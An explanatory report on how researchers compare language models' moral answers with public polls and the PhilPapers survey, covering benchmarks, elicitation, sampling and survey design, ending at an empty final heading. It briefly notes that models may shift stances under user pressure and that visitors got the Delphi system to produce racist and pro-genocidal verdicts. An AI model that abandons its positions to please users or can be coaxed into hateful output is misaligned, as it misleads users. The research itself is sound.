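# Comparing the moral views of language models with those of the public and of professional philosophers

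## What is being compared, and why it matters

Language models are computer programs that produce text. The best known, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary language, and people ask them about right and wrong as well as practical matters. Since about 2020, researchers have compared models' answers to moral questions with those of ordinary people and, more recently, of academic philosophers.

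People's conduct, their survey responses, professional philosophers and AI models point to different answers on whether it is permissible to eat meat. Most people eat meat, which implies that they find it permissible. Yet more than 80 percent of people in a 2017 US survey agreed that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans can, according to *Reasoned Politics*, a work on the writer Magnus Vinding's website. Someone can hold that view and still think eating meat is permissible, but the two are in some tension. Professional philosophers split on the question in the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that when David Freeborn, a professor at the university's London campus, put the 2020 survey to a variety of AI models, their answers favoured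 vegetarianism or veganism.

In this report, majority practice means what most people do, as distinct from what they tell a survey. Reformist opinion is the view of people who argue that a common practice is wrong and should change. It only partly overlaps with academic opinion, because many philosophers defend eating meat and many campaigners against it have never taught philosophy. A model's stated stance is the position it gives when asked a moral question, whatever the cause. The reference group is the people whose survey answers a researcher compares with the model's.

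### How a model comes to have an answer

A model's answers result from two stages of training. In the first, developers collect an enormous amount of text, split it into tokens (words or parts of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable next time. After training on enough text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. A passage about eating meat might continue as a recipe, a doctor's advice, a campaigner's condemnation or a farmer's defence, depending on how it began and on the training text.

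People who write about the ethics of meat are not a fair sample of people who eat it, because those who eat it without a second thought rarely write about it. So even at this stage there is little reason to expect a model's moral answers to follow majority practice, although it is hard to say in advance which way they will lean.

After this first stage, a model is poor at conversation and may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore give it further training, known as post-training, which shapes how it answers users. They show it example conversations with good answers. Usually they also have people or other models judge which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, has students build a chatbot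 in this order, from tokens through the first training to the example conversations. The developer's own choices shape the model most directly during post-training, for instance on whether it should give a straight answer to a question about abortion or survey the arguments.

Freeborn conjectures that the stances he found may come from the training data and from system prompts, which are instructions a developer places before the conversation. An outsider who sees only the finished model can rarely tell which of these produced a given answer. Freeborn also advises caution about calling the answers beliefs, because a model often simulates a persona the prompt suggests and may change its position under pressure from the user. He still thinks the surveys are informative about the stances models express in the kind of conversation most users have with them, and this more modest claim is enough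 to justify the comparison.

### Why anyone makes the comparison

Most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and most accepted that a husband had legal power over his wife. Few would defend either now. Most people today probably also accept some practices that are wrong, and critics of meat-eating think it is one of them. A model that repeats majority opinion would repeat such errors to a very large number of people.

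Delphi, an early system that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, shows on a small scale how this can happen. It was an attempt to predict people's moral judgments from a large collection of them. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tested it with about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, for example that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi's output contradicted 1.3 percent of the statements overall, and about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that the group *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2 percent.

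They take the difference as a sign that the model had picked up people's aspirations along with their prejudices. That seems fair, but part of the difference has a more mundane explanation. A statement that people from North Korea lack a certain right may accurately describe North Korea.

Jiang and colleagues connect the problem to the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover people's underlying moral principles by looking for patterns in their judgments on many cases. He later added that a belief may be rejected if it conflicts with principles of justice, even if nearly everyone holds it. Delphi learned patterns from people's judgments but had no such principles for correcting them.

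Departing from the majority view is still not safe. Educated reformers have made terrible mistakes, and eugenics had respectable academic support in the early twentieth century. If a model's answers lean towards the opinions of the people who wrote its training text, or of the staff who chose its post-training, then a minority's views reach millions of users who may take them for neutral advice. Competition between companies may not help much, because a user who asks a second company's model may get the same answer. Freeborn found that models often agreed with one another even on questions that divide philosophers, which surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok so differently.

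Comparing a model's moral views with those of the public or of philosophers can show whose opinion a user is likely to hear, but it cannot settle who is right about meat. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar go further in *Beyond Verdicts*, arguing that outside extreme cases there is no attainable "ground truth" to score a model against, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems beyond a certain complexity.

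### Stance, prediction and reasoning

Studies in this field ask three different things of a model, and often run them together.

One thing a study can compare is the stance the model states. For example, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a girl who laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. It asks the model to rate how wrong this is, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and to reply with only the number. The prompt doesn't mention what other people think.

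Another question is how well the model predicts what a given group of people would judge. These predictions can be right or wrong, and a poll can check them. The last question is how well the model reasons about morality, which means noticing the considerations that matter, weighing them sensibly and giving a coherent argument.

A model that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at the others. However accurately it estimates public opinion, it could take any position itself. For example, it might state that eating meat is wrong, estimate quite accurately how many Americans disagree, and support its position with a bad argument.

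Confusion between a model's own moral verdict and its prediction of other people's usually arises in the scoring. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether an act is wrong and marks the answer against the majority verdict of a crowd. A model that gives the minority answer loses the point, but we can't tell from the score whether it predicted the crowd badly or wasn't predicting the crowd at all. This design is common. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 (75 percent) compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' judgments. Only 27 (39 percent) assessed the quality of the reasoning. The review left out some papers that dealt narrowly with a model's alignment or its moral and cultural identity, so its figures describe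 tests of competence better than opinion surveys.

Philosophers can also play two different roles in these comparisons. A comparison based on the PhilPapers survey counts how many of them chose each option. For *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues (2025) recruited specialists in moral philosophy to write responses to 12 new scenarios, then picked the best response to each, considering its sophistication and depth. These responses serve as a standard of good analysis. A model could fall well short of that standard and still reach the verdict that most philosophers would endorse.

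### From benchmarks to opinion surveys

The first large tests measured how well models could predict people's moral judgments. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with an answer key) of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and what the researchers called commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote short first-person stories, and the model had to identify the ones that contained a clearly wrong act. Other workers relabelled the stories, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. Longer stories came from an internet forum whose users vote on whether the storyteller was in the wrong. The researchers included only those with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement.

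ALBERT-xxlarge had the best average score, with 71.0 percent on the ordinary test and 47.9 percent on a harder version that excluded items answerable from superficial cues. Random guessing would score 24.2 percent. These results are for models from around 2020 and don't measure how current ones perform.

Hendrycks and colleagues told their writers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, because they wanted clear cases. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means that a high score on ETHICS shows agreement with people only where people already agree. They also tested whether a model's uncertainty would separate about 1,000 disputed stories from the clear ones. The three models they tried scored between 56 and 69 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

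Delphi was the more ambitious and more notorious project. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on most of a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, some of which came from ETHICS (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). It handled changes of context that caused errors in other systems of the time. For example, it rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On examples outside its training data, its output matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model.

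The gap makes Delphi's advantage look somewhat larger than it is. Delphi was trained on the same kind of material used in the test, and the 2025 version of the study reports that GPT-3 rose to 82.8 percent once its prompt included worked examples. That version also describes the crowdworkers as mainly educated, white Americans, and gives an example of the effect on Delphi, which called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

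*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first Delphi paper, objects to the project at a more basic level. Each training example pairs a situation *s* with a person's written judgment *j*. Training presumably raises the sum of log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the examples, where *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to judgment *j* in situation *s*. At best, the model's probabilities would then match the spread of answers from a poll of the people who supplied the judgments, so one should not expect a general sense of ethics to emerge. This seems an accurate account of what the training aims at, and the Delphi team did describe its model as descriptive.

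The public read Delphi's outputs as moral stances. An output of "it's wrong" looks like a stance to whoever reads it, even if the people who built the system meant it as a forecast. The institute had first billed Delphi as a "moral machine", according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, and visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. The demonstration still drew more than four million queries.

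Around 2023, the emphasis moved from scoring models' moral answers against a key to surveying their views. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models a survey with 687 clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Ambiguous cases have no answer key, so the survey measures which action a model chooses and how consistently it does so. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. Some had clear preferences even in ambiguous cases, where the closed-source models tended to agree with each other.

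Other researchers reused questions from existing polls, so they could compare models with people without running a new survey. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) compares older models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, with responses to the World Values Survey and to a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Some models' moral scores varied far less than people's answers and leaned towards judging things acceptable. Another model came closer to the human pattern.

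Surveys of philosophers were the latest addition. Freeborn's test is one example. Another is *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that put the survey's core questions to five systems from five companies. The same prompt asked each system how it would answer "if you had opinions on them". That wording avoids the common reply that an AI has no opinions, but it also makes every answer hypothetical.

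## Choosing the questions and the people to compare with

Researchers who reuse an existing poll must accept the original pollster's decisions about who took part, what the interviewer asked and which answers people could give. Those decisions matter a good deal when comparing groups. For example, about half of Americans told a pollster in 2026 that abortion is morally acceptable, while more than 80 percent of philosophers called it permissible in 2020, but the two groups answered different questions.

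### Surveys of the public

The World Values Survey has the broadest coverage. Social scientists have run it in waves since 1981. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a page from the German data archive GESIS. In each country, a national team draws a representative sample of adults who have lived in private households there for the past six months, whatever their nationality. The minimum sample is 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants.

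For the moral questions, interviewers ask people to rate a list of actions, including abortion, divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The middle of this scale is hard to interpret. Someone who picks 5 for abortion may think it justifiable in about half of cases, or may be unsure. To compare these answers with a model's yes or no, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, and different cut-offs can produce different majorities.

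Many users of the survey work with two summary scores instead of the separate answers. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) plots societies on two axes, following a method by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival to self-expression values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) describes traditional societies as ones where people defer to authority, hold absolute moral standards, take pride in their nation, and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. The axes come from factor analysis, which finds a few dimensions behind many correlated answers. In an analysis of ten indicators, the two dimensions explained more than 70 percent of the variation between countries.

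A researcher can plot a model on the map like another country by asking it the same ten questions, but its position is a poor guide to its moral views. The 70 percent refers to differences between national averages, and people within a country differ in many ways that the axes miss. Most of the indicators also aren't moral judgments. The first axis includes the importance of God and national pride as well as abortion, and the second includes whether a person has signed a petition. A model has no nationality and signs no petitions, so part of its position comes from answers that mean very little. Its answers to individual questions about abortion or euthanasia are more informative.

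In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in 40 countries about eight topics, including abortion, divorce, gambling and drinking alcohol. They could call each one morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Someone who has no objection to drinking might choose either "acceptable" or "not a moral issue", so the "acceptable" figure alone understates how many people have no objection.

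Gallup (2026) has the most convenient list of questions for the United States. Gallup has asked Americans about the morality of various behaviours every May since 2001. In 2026 it interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone and put each question to about 750 of them, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points. Interviewers ask people whether they believe each behaviour is, in general, morally acceptable or morally wrong, "regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal". They record "depends on the situation" and "not a moral issue" only if someone volunteers them, and few people do. On gay or lesbian relations, 1 percent gave each of these answers.

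Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports the 2026 results for all 20 items. Birth control had the most support, with 83 percent calling it acceptable. For abortion, 49 percent called it acceptable and 41 percent called it wrong. Half of the items concern sex, marriage, contraception or gender, and most of the rest concern animals, medical research or matters of life and death. None of the 20 is about lying, breaking promises or helping the poor. So a model that agrees with most Americans on this list agrees with them largely about sexual ethics.

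The General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, samples adults in US households. Some of its questions are about whether something is wrong, and others are about whether it should be legal. On sex before marriage, people choose between always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes and not wrong at all. On abortion, interviewers ask whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in particular circumstances, for example if she became pregnant through rape, or if she is married and wants no more children. The answers on abortion don't show how many people think such an abortion is wrong but should be legal.

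### How the PhilPapers survey works

The main source for philosophers' views is the PhilPapers survey. For the 2020 edition, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 people, of whom 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, they invited all regular staff of philosophy departments that offer a bachelor's degree and have at least four members. Elsewhere they invited only philosophers who had published in English.

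Bourget and Chalmers's survey had 100 questions. Everyone got the 40 main questions and a random 10 of the other 60, and could then answer the rest, as 925 people did. The abortion question was among the 60. About 300 people got each of these questions by random assignment, and typically another 800 reached it because they chose to continue. People who enjoy answering philosophical questions might have unusual views, but Bourget and Chalmers found that including them made little difference to the abortion result. Counting people who skipped the question, 79.0 percent of the randomly assigned group called abortion permissible, compared with 77.7 percent of everyone who saw it.

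For each question, respondents could "accept" a view or "lean toward" it, and the main results add the two together. The survey's website also gives weighted scores, which are a finer measure: 0 for rejecting a view, 0.75 for leaning toward it and 1 for accepting it. Respondents could also judge each option separately and endorse several. They could instead write in an alternative or say that they were undecided, and the results group such answers as "other". The main percentages leave out people who skipped a question or did not feel familiar enough with it.

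### What philosophers answered on moral questions

Two of the questions describe emergencies. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, pushing a man off a bridge will save the five.

Two other questions concern moral theory. The one on normative ethics offers three broad approaches. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have better results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The question on meta-ethics concerns moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

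| Question | Percentage accepting or leaning toward each answer | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion (first trimester, no special circumstances) | permissible 81.7; impermissible 13.1 | 5.4 |
| Trolley | switch 63.4; don't switch 13.3 | 23.4 |
| Footbridge | don't push 56.0; push 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics 37.0; deontology 32.1; consequentialism 30.6 | 18.2 |
| Meta-ethics | moral realism 62.1; moral anti-realism 26.1 | 11.8 |

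The figures for normative ethics add up to more than 100 percent because about 15 percent of respondents combined theories. Among all who answered, 25.0 percent endorsed virtue ethics alone, 21.4 percent consequentialism alone and 19.7 percent deontology alone. No theory has a majority, whether or not combined answers are included, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to agree with philosophers about normative ethics.

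Including "other" answers can also make a comparison misleading. If we drop them from the trolley question, the share who would switch rises from 63 to about 83 percent. When a model has to pick one of the two listed options, we should compare it with the higher figure, because it could not answer "other".

Answers to the trolley question also depended on whether people had already seen the footbridge case. Leaving out "other" answers, 77.5 percent of those who had seen it chose to switch, compared with 89.2 percent of those who hadn't. (The paper's summary table reverses these two columns, but its text and detailed breakdown support this reading.) The difference came from people who would not push the man. Having refused to kill one person to save five, they were apparently more reluctant to do it by turning the trolley. Bourget and Chalmers also tested nine other pairs of related questions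 and found no clear effect of order, so the trolley case seems unusual.

### What changed between 2009 and 2020

The published figure for virtue ethics rose from 18.2 percent in the 2009 survey to 37.0 percent in the 2020 survey because the two surveys used different methods. The 2009 survey covered just 99 departments, mostly ones in a well-known ranking, and made it harder to choose several answers. When Bourget and Chalmers looked at comparable departments and counted only people who chose a single theory, the figure was 18.2 percent in both years.

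On this stricter basis, support for moral realism rose from 56.4 to 59.9 percent. Deontology and consequentialism each lost two or three percentage points, mainly to the answer "other". The share who would leave the trolley alone grew from 7.6 to 11.9 percent. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, support for consequentialism fell from 29.4 to 23.7 percent, and support for switching the trolley fell from 74.8 to 67.4 percent.

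The change in answers to the trolley question between 2009 and 2020 may be due to question order rather than a change in philosophers' views. The footbridge question was new in 2020, and people who saw it before the trolley question were less willing to switch. Excluding "other" answers, about 90 percent chose to switch in 2009, almost the same as the 89.2 percent in 2020 among those who saw the trolley question first. The abortion question was also new in 2020, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

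### Which philosophers these are

The survey mostly describes analytic philosophy in the English-speaking world. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,004 work in the United States and 203 in Britain. About 1,430 place themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments, and only 113 in the continental one. Bourget and Chalmers left out questions from non-Western traditions because they found it too hard to write ones that enough respondents would be familiar with. They acknowledge that they could have done more to reflect the diversity of the subject.

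Most respondents are not specialists in ethics either. The most common specialisms were epistemology (the study of knowledge) and metaphysics, followed by normative ethics. The share of philosophers who publish mainly on metaphysics and epistemology was 1.54 times as large among respondents as among the people invited. For those who publish mainly on value theory, which includes ethics, the ratio was 0.89. Reweighting the answers for specialism and gender lowers the figure for switching the trolley by three points and changes the abortion figure by about one point. That is reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct the results if some of the 77 percent who did not reply were less likely to do so because of their views.

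Specialists in normative ethics differ only a little from other respondents. Leaving out "other" answers, 87.8 percent of specialists would switch the trolley, compared with 82.1 percent of non-specialists, and 24.2 percent would push the man, compared with 29.4 percent. The gap is wider on theory, where 48.7 percent of specialists favour deontology, compared with 37.2 percent of non-specialists. The paper does not list abortion or moral realism among the statistically significant differences between the two groups. This suggests that a comparison with ethicists alone would give similar results on those two questions, though the sample has so few specialists that it could miss a modest difference.

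Religion divides philosophers much more sharply on abortion. The correlation between believing in God and calling abortion permissible is −0.65, where −1 would be perfect opposition. Only 18.9 percent of respondents accept or lean toward theism, far below the share of Americans who believe in God. So if philosophers are more permissive about abortion than the public, the reason may be religion more than their training in philosophy. Similarly, a model that gives the philosophers' answer may have picked up the views of secular, educated people in general, a group that includes most philosophers.

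### Matching the wording

Philosophers and the public were asked different questions about abortion, which makes it hard to tell which group a model is closer to. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about a first-trimester abortion with no special circumstances, while Gallup asked the public about abortion in general. Someone who accepts early abortions but condemns late ones would tell Bourget and Chalmers that abortion is permissible and might well tell Gallup that it is wrong, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. But some of Gallup's respondents may have been thinking of rape or a danger to the woman's life, which would make them more accepting and narrow the gap. We can't tell from these two surveys how much of the 33-point gap comes from the wording.

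A question about the law is a worse match. People can think something is wrong without wanting to ban it, as many do with adultery. They can also accept something morally and still oppose recognising it in law. In 2010, 52 percent of Gallup's respondents called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, but only 44 percent wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages. By 2026 the figures were 62 and 65 percent. A researcher who used the marriage question as a stand-in for the moral one would have underestimated acceptance by eight points in 2010 and overestimated it by only three points in 2026.

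The table sets out which moral questions to the public have a reasonable counterpart in the PhilPapers survey.

| Topic | Question to the public | Question to philosophers | Fair pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | Morally acceptable or wrong? (Gallup) | Permissible or impermissible? | Yes |
| Abortion, moral | Acceptable or wrong in general? (Gallup) | Permissible in the first trimester? | Roughly |
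| Abortion, legal | Should it be legal in this case? (General Social Survey) | Permissible in the first trimester? | No |
| Animals | Is wearing fur, or testing medicines on animals, acceptable? (Gallup) | Permissible to eat animals or animal products? | No |
| Genetics | Is cloning humans acceptable? (Gallup) | Is human genetic engineering permissible? | No |
| Gender | Is changing one's gender acceptable? (Gallup) | Is gender biological, psychological, social or unreal? | No |
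| Euthanasia, divorce, gay relations | Several polls | None | No |
| Trolley and footbridge | None in these polls | What ought one to do? | No |
| Moral theory | None in these polls | Which theory is right? | No |

Some of the bad pairs have similar topics, but their questions are about different things. Gender is on both lists, but the philosophers' question is about what gender is, and a person could give any of the four answers and still think that changing one's gender is acceptable. Cloning and genetic engineering both interfere with human reproduction, but people may object to one and not the other.

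Psychologists have tested the trolley cases on non-philosophers, and their results can substitute for a poll if the scenarios match. But the participants are often students or online volunteers, so they don't represent the public the way Gallup's sample does. Questions on moral theory are harder to put to the public, because most people have never heard of deontology and a pollster who explained it would probably influence the answer.

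That leaves one pair of questions that match well and one pair that match roughly, which is weak evidence for any general claim that models lean towards one side. The best remedy is to ask a representative sample of the public the philosophers' questions, word for word. A cheaper one is to ask the model each question in its original wording, using Gallup's question to compare it with Americans and Bourget and Chalmers's question to compare it with philosophers. Each comparison is then fair by itself, but if the model is closer to the philosophers, the difference in wording could still be part of the reason.

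### What goes wrong with a poor choice

It is easy to mistake American opinion for the world's, because so much of the convenient data is American. A model that disagrees with most Americans about the death penalty may agree with most people in another country. Even Americans can be too broad a group to compare with. Gallup reports that Democrats are 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to find abortion acceptable, so a model that matches the national average may be far from both parties.

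Pooling everyone in the World Values Survey doesn't solve this problem. The minimum sample is the same for Uruguay as for Pakistan, which has about seventy times as many people. If both countries supply the minimum, a simple average of respondents gives each Uruguayan about seventy times the weight of each Pakistani. A researcher can weight countries by population, or compare the model with each country separately, which also shows which countries' views it matches poorly.

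A model can appear to disagree with the public because the survey data are old. In 2001, 53 percent of Americans told Gallup that homosexual behaviour was morally wrong, and 40 percent that it was acceptable. In 2026, 62 percent called gay or lesbian relations acceptable. Gallup softened the wording over the years, which may account for part of the change. A model that answers "acceptable" matches the minority in the first poll and the majority in the second. Opinion also does not always move in the same direction. Acceptance of gay relations peaked at 71 percent in 2022, and between 2025 and 2026 acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours on Gallup's list fell by six to nine points.

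International survey data also become dated. *New dataset versions*, a notice from the European Values Study, a sister project of the World Values Survey, reports that the World Values Survey's seventh wave closed with an update in April 2024 that included interviews from India in 2023. A researcher who uses this wave may therefore be comparing one country in 2017 with another in 2023. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The age of the data is probably a smaller problem for the PhilPapers survey, because few of the philosophers who answered both editions changed their views much.

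A comparison with philosophers can also go wrong if it counts questions that have nothing to do with morality. About half of the 100 PhilPapers questions concern metaphysics and epistemology, such as whether time travel is possible. Only about 30 fall under value theory, and some of these aren't moral questions either, such as whether beauty is objective. On a strict count, just six are about whether an act is permissible or what someone ought to do: abortion, capital punishment, eating animals, human genetic engineering, and the trolley and footbridge cases. A model could give the philosophers' most popular answer to 80 of the other 94 questions and to none of these six. Its overall agreement would be 80 percent, although it disagreed with them on every practical moral question. Using only the 40 main questions makes little difference, because they include just three of the six and leave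 out abortion.

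## Getting a usable answer from the model

After choosing the questions, a researcher has to decide how to put them to the model and what to record as its answer, a step known as elicitation. A model may answer the same moral question differently when the format changes, so the researcher can easily mistake an effect of the format for an opinion.

### Forced choice or free text

A forced-choice question makes the model pick one of the listed options. Most polls use this format, and a computer can score thousands of answers. But few people talk to a chatbot this way. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat usually gets several paragraphs, and a model that picks "permissible" from a list may spend most of those paragraphs on the case against. Free text is closer to what users read, but somebody has to decide which position, if any, each answer takes.

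When forced choice fails, the answer usually changes with the form of the question. Scherrer and colleagues designed their 2023 survey, MoralChoice, to detect this. Each scenario describes a situation and two possible actions. In one, your terminally ill mother is in constant pain and asks you to help her die, and you can help or refuse. The survey presents each scenario in three forms. In the first, the model chooses between actions labeled A and B by giving a letter. In the second, it repeats the action it would take. In the third, it answers yes or no to whether it prefers one action to the other. Most models were less certain in the yes-or-no form. This may be partly because that form asks what the model prefers, while the other two ask what it would do.

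The natural way to start comparing a model with a poll is to use the poll's own wording and make the model choose one of the answers. A tester can then ask some of the same questions in open-ended form. If the two sets of answers often conflict, the forced choices are a poor guide to what the model tells users.

### Whose view the question asks for

A tester can ask for the model's own stance directly, as in "Is it wrong to eat meat?" Adding "if you had opinions", as the LessWrong post on the PhilPapers survey did, gets more answers but doesn't specify whose opinions the model should imagine having. The model might give those of a typical philosopher or a typical user. The tester can check for this by comparing the hypothetical answers with the direct ones on questions where the model gives both.

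Role-play causes a similar problem. One MoralChoice scenario tells the model that it is a doctor at a refugee camp without medicine. The model's answer could be a view about what is right or a guess at what such a doctor would do.

The question "What percentage of Americans think it is wrong to eat meat?" asks the model for a prediction, and an accurate prediction is no evidence that the model shares the majority's opinion. A pollster who correctly predicts that 49 percent of Americans will call abortion morally acceptable could personally think it acceptable or unacceptable.

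A model can also predict the answers of groups that disagree with each other. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two models estimate how people in 32 countries answered questions about family and gender roles. One of them, Llama 3.3, was most accurate for India, South Africa, the United States, Switzerland and Italy. Because Indians and the Swiss disagree about family life, Llama's accuracy for both does not show that it shares the views of either.

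It is best to ask for the model's own stance and its prediction of the majority's views in separate conversations. If the answers conflict, the model is treating these as different questions. If they match on every topic, the model may share the majority's views, or it may be reporting them both times.

### One answer or many

Models generate each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Getting a single answer takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the model would produce the same answer next time. Asking the same question repeatedly gives a response distribution, the share of answers for each option.

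Some researchers treat these repeated answers as if they came from different people. Dillion and colleagues tested how well this works. They recruited 727 Americans online, representative of the country in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 144 short moral scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They then gave each scenario to four models 500 times.

They also asked the models directly how people would answer. In one prompt, they asked what proportion of people would choose each of the nine ratings. In others, they asked for the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of people's ratings, then used these to build a bell-shaped distribution cut off at the ends of the scale. The table shows the percentage of answers that would have to move to a different rating for the model's distribution to match the human one, so lower is better.

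| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 65 | 61 | 54 | 63 |
| Asking for proportions | 47 | 38 | 27 | 55 |
| Asking for mean and standard deviation | 32 | 34 | 30 | 37 |

Every model did better with direct questions on this measure. GPT-5 did well when asked for proportions, while the weaker models did better when they only had to estimate a mean and a spread. The advantage of proportions in the table is less secure than it looks, though, because GPT-3.5 and Qwen did worse with proportions than with repeated sampling on a measure that also counts how far the answers would have to move.

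The comparison is also flawed because the repeated prompt asked the model for its own rating of the scenario, while the direct prompts asked how people would rate it. A model with a firm opinion should give nearly the same rating 500 times, even if it could accurately predict how much people disagree.

The second part of the study avoids this problem. Dillion and colleagues took 38 questions on family values from the International Social Survey Programme, which runs the same survey in many countries. The repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, so both methods concerned people's answers. On the 36 questions with fixed options, with all countries pooled, repeated sampling put 52 percent of GPT-4.1's answers in the wrong place, compared with 13 percent when the model estimated proportions. The figures for Llama 3.3 were 55 and 24 percent. The survey data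 came out after both models' training ended, so the models can't have memorised these results, although they may have been trained on earlier rounds.

Repeated sampling does badly here because a model's answers vary much less than people's do, a problem called variance collapse. One common remedy is persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama the age, sex, religion, education and other details of 500 real respondents from each country. This reduced the error from 55 to 37 percent, still well above the 24 percent for proportions. The model's answers also correlated only weakly (0.28) with those of the individuals it was imitating.

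Repeated sampling is a good way to measure how firmly a model takes a position, but not how much the public disagrees. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't replace either measurement. GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings had almost no relation to how far they were from the human average, and GPT-4o-mini's errors were somewhat larger when it was more confident.

### The order of the options

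Some models favour whichever option comes first, or the letter A. Suppose a model picks option A 80 percent of the time, whatever it stands for. If "permissible" is always option A, the tester will report that the model calls abortion permissible 80 percent of the time. If the options were swapped, the figure would be 20 percent.

Scherrer and colleagues therefore presented each of their three versions of every question in both orders, which makes six forms. Each model answered each ambiguous scenario 60 times, ten per form, and each clear one 30 times.

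They then separated two reasons why a model might look undecided. Let *p* be the share of answers that favour the first action. The entropy of the answers is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it is evenly split. The researchers calculated the entropy within each form and averaged it. They also calculated a consistency score, *C*, which is 1 if the shares are the same in all six forms and falls as they diverge. It follows from their definitions that

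entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within a form + (1 − *C*).

For example, one model might always choose to help the mother in three of the forms and always refuse in the other three, while another might split evenly in all six. Both have a pooled share of 50 percent and an entropy of 1. But the first has no uncertainty within any form and a consistency of 0, so its apparent indecision comes entirely from the format. The second has a consistency of 1 and really is undecided.

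In the survey's clear cases, three small OpenAI models looked uncertain mainly because their answers changed with the form of the question, whereas some small models from Google and the research group BigScience were uncertain whatever the form. Some models strongly preferred the wrong action even in these cases. At least seven of the 28, for example, strongly preferred to cheat at cards by dealing from the bottom of the deck.

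GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed most closely of the closed-source models in the ambiguous cases. Each refused to help the mother die in at least 75 percent of its answers. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced this agreement, but didn't test that.

These models are long out of date. GPT-4's results also need extra caution because it wrote the clear scenarios itself and was told to make one action the obvious choice. It is therefore unsurprising that it consistently chose that action, though human annotators did check the scenarios. The method of separating indecision from inconsistency is still useful for newer models.

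### System prompts

Researchers usually query a model through a programming interface, without the system prompt that the company uses in its consumer product. They can leave the system prompt empty or write one. An empty prompt makes different companies' models easier to compare, while the product's own prompt would produce answers closer to what users see.

To prevent refusals, Scherrer and colleagues instructed the model, for example, to answer only with A or B and not to begin with "As an AI language model". This got answers to most of the questions that models had declined. But a model may normally decline such questions when a user asks them, so a survey that forbids refusals could report a stance that users never encounter. Running some questions without the instruction shows how common refusals are and whether the remaining answers still divide in the same way.

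Companies can also change a model behind the interface without notice, which is why the MoralChoice team recorded the dates of its queries.

### Who codes free text

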